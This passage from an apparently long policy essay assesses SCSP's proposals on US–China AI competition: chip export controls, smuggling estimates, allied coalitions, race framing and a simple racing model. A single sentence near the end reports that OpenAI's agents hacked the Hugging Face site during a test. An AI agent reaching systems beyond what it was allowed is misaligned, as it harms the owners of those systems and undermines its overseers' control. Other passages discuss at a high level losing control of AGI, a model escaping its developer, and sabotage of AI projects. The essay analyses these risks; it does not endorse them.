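The H200 sales are hard to reconcile with SCSP's 2022 proposals, which predate all these decisions. SCSP wanted to deny sensitive technology to all Chinese companies, but one licence lets ByteDance buy 100,000 chips. The treatment of Chinese-owned firms abroad and the November rule are both close to what SCSP asked for. Strider and SCSP had warned before the rule that data centres in other countries could help China get round the controls.

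In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticized "mixed signals", as Congress was considering limits on rented compute just after the H200 decision. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* presented a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, but said some mixture of the two was more likely.

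### Substitution, smuggling and retaliation

The most common objection to export controls is that they make China build its own chip industry faster. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls "clearly accelerated" a drive for self-reliance that Beijing had begun long before, while making limited progress towards their goals.

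In September 2026 the technology site TechRadar ran an article headlined *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. The apparent proof was a Morgan Stanley analysis, reported by the *South China Morning Post*, of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on other countries, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. The share contributing more broadly to self-sufficiency rose from 41 to about 60 percent.

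These figures show where Chinese investors are putting their money, but not whether the companies' products work. A company can sell shares for years before it replaces a foreign supplier. The figures also don't separate the effect of American controls from that of Chinese industrial policy, which would have favoured such companies anyway. TechRadar's count of 21 companies for the one-in-five share in 2026 also looks wrong, because it would imply about 105 listings that year, nearly half the total for the whole period.

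Another argument comes from *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026), which summarises a European Commission study. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent after 2020, while China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. Klement concludes that the controls merely moved American profits to other countries. But most of those years came before the October 2022 controls, and the industry includes the cheap chips in cars and washing machines, which those controls were not meant to stop.

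His better example is Huawei, which released a phone eleven months after the 2022 restrictions with the kind of chip they should have kept out of its reach. Huawei had lost a great deal of business by then, so the case is evidence that controls can hurt a company and that the company can recover. It doesn't show that China can make AI chips cheaply and in large numbers, which is much harder than making a chip for one phone.

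In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and that the United States should combine targeted restrictions with steady investment at home. If so, strict controls make the most sense to those who think the next few years will decide the contest. Delaying China until 2030 would then be worth facing a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035. In a longer competition, that could easily be a bad trade. SCSP's case for controls therefore depends heavily on its claim about the critical window, which is one of its weaker claims.

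Smuggling prevents the controls from causing even a delay. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Universities acquire some, others pass through Southeast Asia, and one importer already under American scrutiny has brought in chips worth $4.6 billion.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the smuggled total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Smugglers may have brought in about as many chips as the January rule would let China buy.

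Supporters of controls can reply that leaks are a reason to enforce them better. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and a Chinese developer planning a huge data centre can't count on getting them. This is fair, but if the estimate is right, anyone who attributes the American lead to a shortage of Chinese compute has to explain how the shortage persisted despite so many extra chips.

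The controls may also have helped Chinese AI abroad, since a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their models. SCSP now regards the spread of these open models as the main contest, so the controls it supports to protect the American lead could be worsening the problem that concerns it more.

Finally, Beijing can retaliate. China dominates the supply of rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced controls that could cut off supplies to foreign magnet and chip manufacturers that did not meet its conditions, but it then suspended the controls. In February 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese firms, and Rhodium Group notes that the ban also limited what companies in other countries could sell to those firms. In *Chained to China* (2025), the USCC expects China to use such pressure more often.

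SCSP did see the vulnerability, and its economy panel recommended stockpiling rare earths and magnets and moving battery production to friendly countries. But a government can ban chip sales quickly, while a new mine or magnet factory takes years to build. The United States began restricting chips before it had protected itself against the obvious response, which was for China to restrict these supplies.

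### Why SCSP wants a coalition

SCSP argues that no democracy can win the technology contest alone, partly because of size. In 2022 it cited a Bloomberg estimate that democracies together produced more than 60 percent of the world's GDP, far more than the United States by itself. Democracies also own different parts of the supply chain, so an American ban achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company can fill the order.

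The four existing international agreements on export controls are poorly suited to coordinating controls on advanced technologies. They concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and mostly work by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of them. SCSP proposed small groups for particular technologies, each made up of the countries that produce them. The group for chipmaking machines might have only a few members, and the groups for biotechnology or quantum computing would have different ones. Smaller groups can agree faster, though still more slowly than a single government can act.

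Export controls require cooperation only from the countries that produce the technology, but winning markets requires persuading the countries that buy it. SCSP pays particular attention to "swing states", countries with close ties to both the US and China that don't want to choose between them. It thinks lectures about Chinese technology won't persuade these countries and that they need trustworthy alternatives they can afford. It draws this lesson from Huawei's success abroad.

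The Baker Institute (2025) has developed a similar idea independently of SCSP. It wants the United States and its allies to finance data centres and power stations together, because a poor country can't run data centres without enough power. By its count, Chinese-linked companies can already influence 147 power plants across Southeast Asia. The proposal would be expensive, which is partly why it is credible, since a ministry choosing a supplier will notice who is offering a loan.

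### India as a test

In February 2025 President Trump and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, launched a "COMPACT" on military cooperation, trade and technology. Under its technology programme, TRUST, the two governments promised a plan for building large data centres in India with American technology, including how to pay for them and power them. They also agreed to cooperate on semiconductors and critical minerals.

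This is close to what SCSP's argument recommends. India would get computing capacity, American companies would get a very large market, and India wouldn't have to cut ties with any other country. India still belonged to BRICS alongside China and Russia, and kept buying Russian oil.

American policy around the compact was much less consistent. The Diffusion Rule, published by the outgoing administration a month before the compact, let 18 close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely but put India among the countries facing limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule, then in August 2025 raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. Washington was punishing India for refusing to choose a side, six months after offering it a partnership that didn't require it to. A trade deal lowered the tariffs in early 2026.

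The November 2026 rule creates a similar problem for other partners. Thailand, a US treaty ally, and Singapore, a close military partner, now need American permission for advanced chips, as do Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. American companies in these countries are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor in Malaysia installs the same chips without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

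The United States has a good reason for these restrictions, since restricted chips seem to reach China through Southeast Asia. The restrictions are also much narrower than the worldwide licensing system they replace. The affected countries can't easily buy chips from China instead while it is short of them itself, and Beijing's treatment of Japanese firms hasn't made it look like a gentler partner.

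Export controls do strain the coalition SCSP wants. SCSP is asking swing states to trust American technology because China might one day use its technology against them, but the controls show those states that Washington can withhold its own. How much they resent this will depend a good deal on how long a licence takes. In 2022 SCSP complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on outdated computer systems and a small group of analysts, and asked for more staff and better software. It mainly wanted to catch violators, but these changes would also help honest companies, such as a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur, get licences sooner.

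## The charge that race talk makes AI more dangerous

SCSP wants export controls to slow China down. In January 2025 it also proposed *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page plan for the United States to speed up and win the race to AGI. SCSP also posted the plan online as a *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*.

SCSP asked the government to run several "moonshot" programmes at once, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI for national security. One would build a large AI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area and put a general in charge. The National Security Council would draw up options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had turned against the United States. Officials who work to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons would also take responsibility for AGI. SCSP wrote that the country could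 "secure dominance for the next century" with such measures.

SCSP also called for international cooperation on AGI security, including joint research and common standards. This is one of nine defensive measures it lists. SCSP doesn't say whether China would take part, and it doesn't discuss the danger that Americans could lose control of an AGI they built themselves.

Critics of race framing think that plans like SCSP's make AI more dangerous for everyone, including the country that wins. Most write about the race in general and never mention SCSP. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) is an exception, and lists Schmidt and SCSP among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

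### From fear of losing to unsafe AI

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. Talk alone can do harm if it changes what leaders think they would lose by coming second.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suppose that American leaders could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which could end in human extinction, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. They will go ahead if they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, but wait if they think it would be only a quarter as bad.

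Schmidt accepts this part of the argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that rivalry could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control". They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, which was a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

Some evidence suggests that competition already makes developers less careful. Miles Brundage points out in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. However, these companies are mainly competing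 with one another, so they would have reasons to hurry even if Washington didn't talk about China.

The link to China is clearer in lobbying. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The governor vetoed the bill, though not necessarily because of the argument about China.

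SCSP supports regulating AI sector by sector, and in the AGI memo it also asked for mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers. Sector rules suit an AI that reads medical scans or approves loans, but they are less useful against a model that escapes from its developer's computers before any hospital or bank has bought it.

In SCSP's own 2025 survey with Gallup, four in five Americans surveyed wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. About one in ten preferred faster development with fewer rules.

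### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a fight. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, attributes this to uncertainty, because a state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack will assume the worst. AI adds to the uncertainty because states can't count models and algorithms by satellite, as they can missile silos.

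Beijing could misread SCSP's proposed attack options. SCSP means them for AGI systems that someone has weaponised against the United States, but Beijing would have to trust an American president to use them only then. Americans can also misread China, as SCSP and Strider may have done when they called China's whole data-centre expansion a state-driven campaign.

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) describe how such suspicions can reinforce themselves. Washington restricted chip sales, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip that it could still sell to China. DeepSeek trained a strong model on that chip, which gave both governments more reason to compete. American officials treated the result as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media treated it as proof that controls had failed and that China should rely on itself.

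In the worst scenario, the race ends in war. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that Beijing might move against Taiwan, when it otherwise wouldn't have, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made there. This is speculation, but SCSP's own description of an American defeat also includes a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

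### What a simple model says about leads and hostility

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put part of the critics' argument into mathematics in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

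The other factor is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. The other team can win only by dropping its own safety below *s − d*, which gives it slightly less than an *s − d* chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is enmity. It will therefore overtake whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader knows this and sets *s* to *d*/*e*, or to 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

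| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Critics of race framing and supporters of a longer American lead can both cite this model, in which doubling enmity halves the leader's safety level and doubling the lead doubles it. A policy that doubled both enmity and the lead would leave the danger unchanged. This is a problem for anyone who defends export controls on safety grounds, because the controls clearly anger Beijing and it is uncertain how much they lengthen the lead.

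The model is heavily simplified. It assumes one race with one winner, and teams that know exactly how much risk they are taking. In reality, nobody knows how likely a given AI system is to cause a disaster, and some safety work helps a company compete, since customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions. The model's units also don't correspond to months, so we can't use it to judge whether a lead of three to seven months is large or small.

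The argument for racing also assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would give America time to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this works only if the government cares about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little sign of it. A government that has said for years that every month counts may find it hard to give up months of its lead for safety.

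More surprisingly, the danger in the model rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Kreps argues nearly the opposite, that fast and visible progress would be safer than a long period in which each state has to guess what the other can do. The two arguments concern different dangers. A developer may be tempted to skip safety tests if it knows a rival is close behind, and a government may be tempted to strike first if it can't tell what its rival can do.

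### Schmidt's case against a Manhattan Project

Two months after SCSP published its AGI memo, its chairman argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* against a Manhattan Project for AI. His co-authors were the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI and had told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that January that "America Must Win the AI War". They criticised a 2024 proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for Congress to fund a single programme for racing to AGI, but didn't mention SCSP's memo.

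Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would provoke an attack. Satellites would easily spot it, and China would act rather than let the United States gain total dominance or lose control of its AI. China could spy on the project, tamper with its training, hack its cooling and power systems or, at the extreme, fire missiles at it. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

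SCSP's plan is less extreme than the one Katzke and Futerman attack. It has several programmes instead of one, and SCSP compares AGI to electrification as well as to the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman also think that keeping a general technological advantage is compatible with avoiding a race to superintelligence, and most of SCSP's work since 2022 is about that kind of advantage. But Chinese officials would be unlikely to see an AGI cluster run by a general on an American military base as ordinary industrial policy.

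The two plans also conflict on practical points. SCSP would build its cluster near Washington, while Schmidt and his co-authors want large data centres far from cities in case someone attacks the centres. SCSP treats sabotage mostly as something the president might order against others, but in Schmidt's paper Americans have to expect it too.

Schmidt still supported competition. The paper also recommends export controls, AI weapons and more domestic chip factories. He has written elsewhere that rivals "should explore limits on AI capabilities" even as they compete.

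Rendall and colleagues doubt that the standoff would work as described. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme, and a government seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres over research that looks harmless. They think leaders might take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then there would be very little time to clarify anyone's intentions.

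### Would China race anyway?

Many supporters of racing reply that American restraint would achieve nothing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that they often claim China would race no matter what the United States did.

The United States shouldn't necessarily race just because China might. Katzke and Futerman compare the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back.

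The result depends heavily on how much a country gains by winning alone. If that prize were worth 9 points instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the country would race no matter what. Race framing matters because it persuades leaders that the prize is enormous. Katzke and Futerman answer that victory could also bring war, loss of control or the end of American democracy, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate the United States as well as its enemies.

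As evidence that China wants AGI, SCSP's memo cited two Beijing research institutes with that aim and Xi Jinping's call for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. These show ambition, but not a crash programme. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and that the government hasn't gathered the country's compute into one effort, as a state-led race would require. Zhu Songchun, who heads one of the two institutes, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI, and thinks AGI needs a body that can interact with the physical world.

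In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that American companies are the ones racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This goes a little too far, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a secret state programme wouldn't appear in a published plan.

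Still, the public evidence poses problems for both sides. If Beijing hasn't started a crash programme, the claim that it would race whatever Americans said looks weak. But American politicians and companies have talked about an AI race since about 2017, so the prediction that such talk would set off a race has also been slow to come true.

### The talks of 2026

Critics say that race framing makes cooperation harder. The Trump administration's AI plan, published in July 2025, opened by announcing a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that when the plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this line made things harder for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

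The two governments nevertheless talked about AI. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the meeting.

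Rivalry therefore doesn't rule out talks, even in a month when Washington was tightening its chip controls. Supporters of a hard line could credit American strength with persuading China to talk, but fear of accidents is at least as good an explanation. The United States had better chips and models throughout the previous years too, and it had loosened its controls in January. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, which gave both governments a reason to want a direct line to each other.

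The results were also limited. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. An incident channel might prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't stop either country from cutting corners on safety. Neither government has announced a way to check what the other is building.

Checking compliance would be difficult because inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without learning military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are less hopeful about AI in general because its military and civilian uses often look identical. Strider had a similar problem in China, where it could find data centres from public sources but often couldn't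 tell how much computing they could do.
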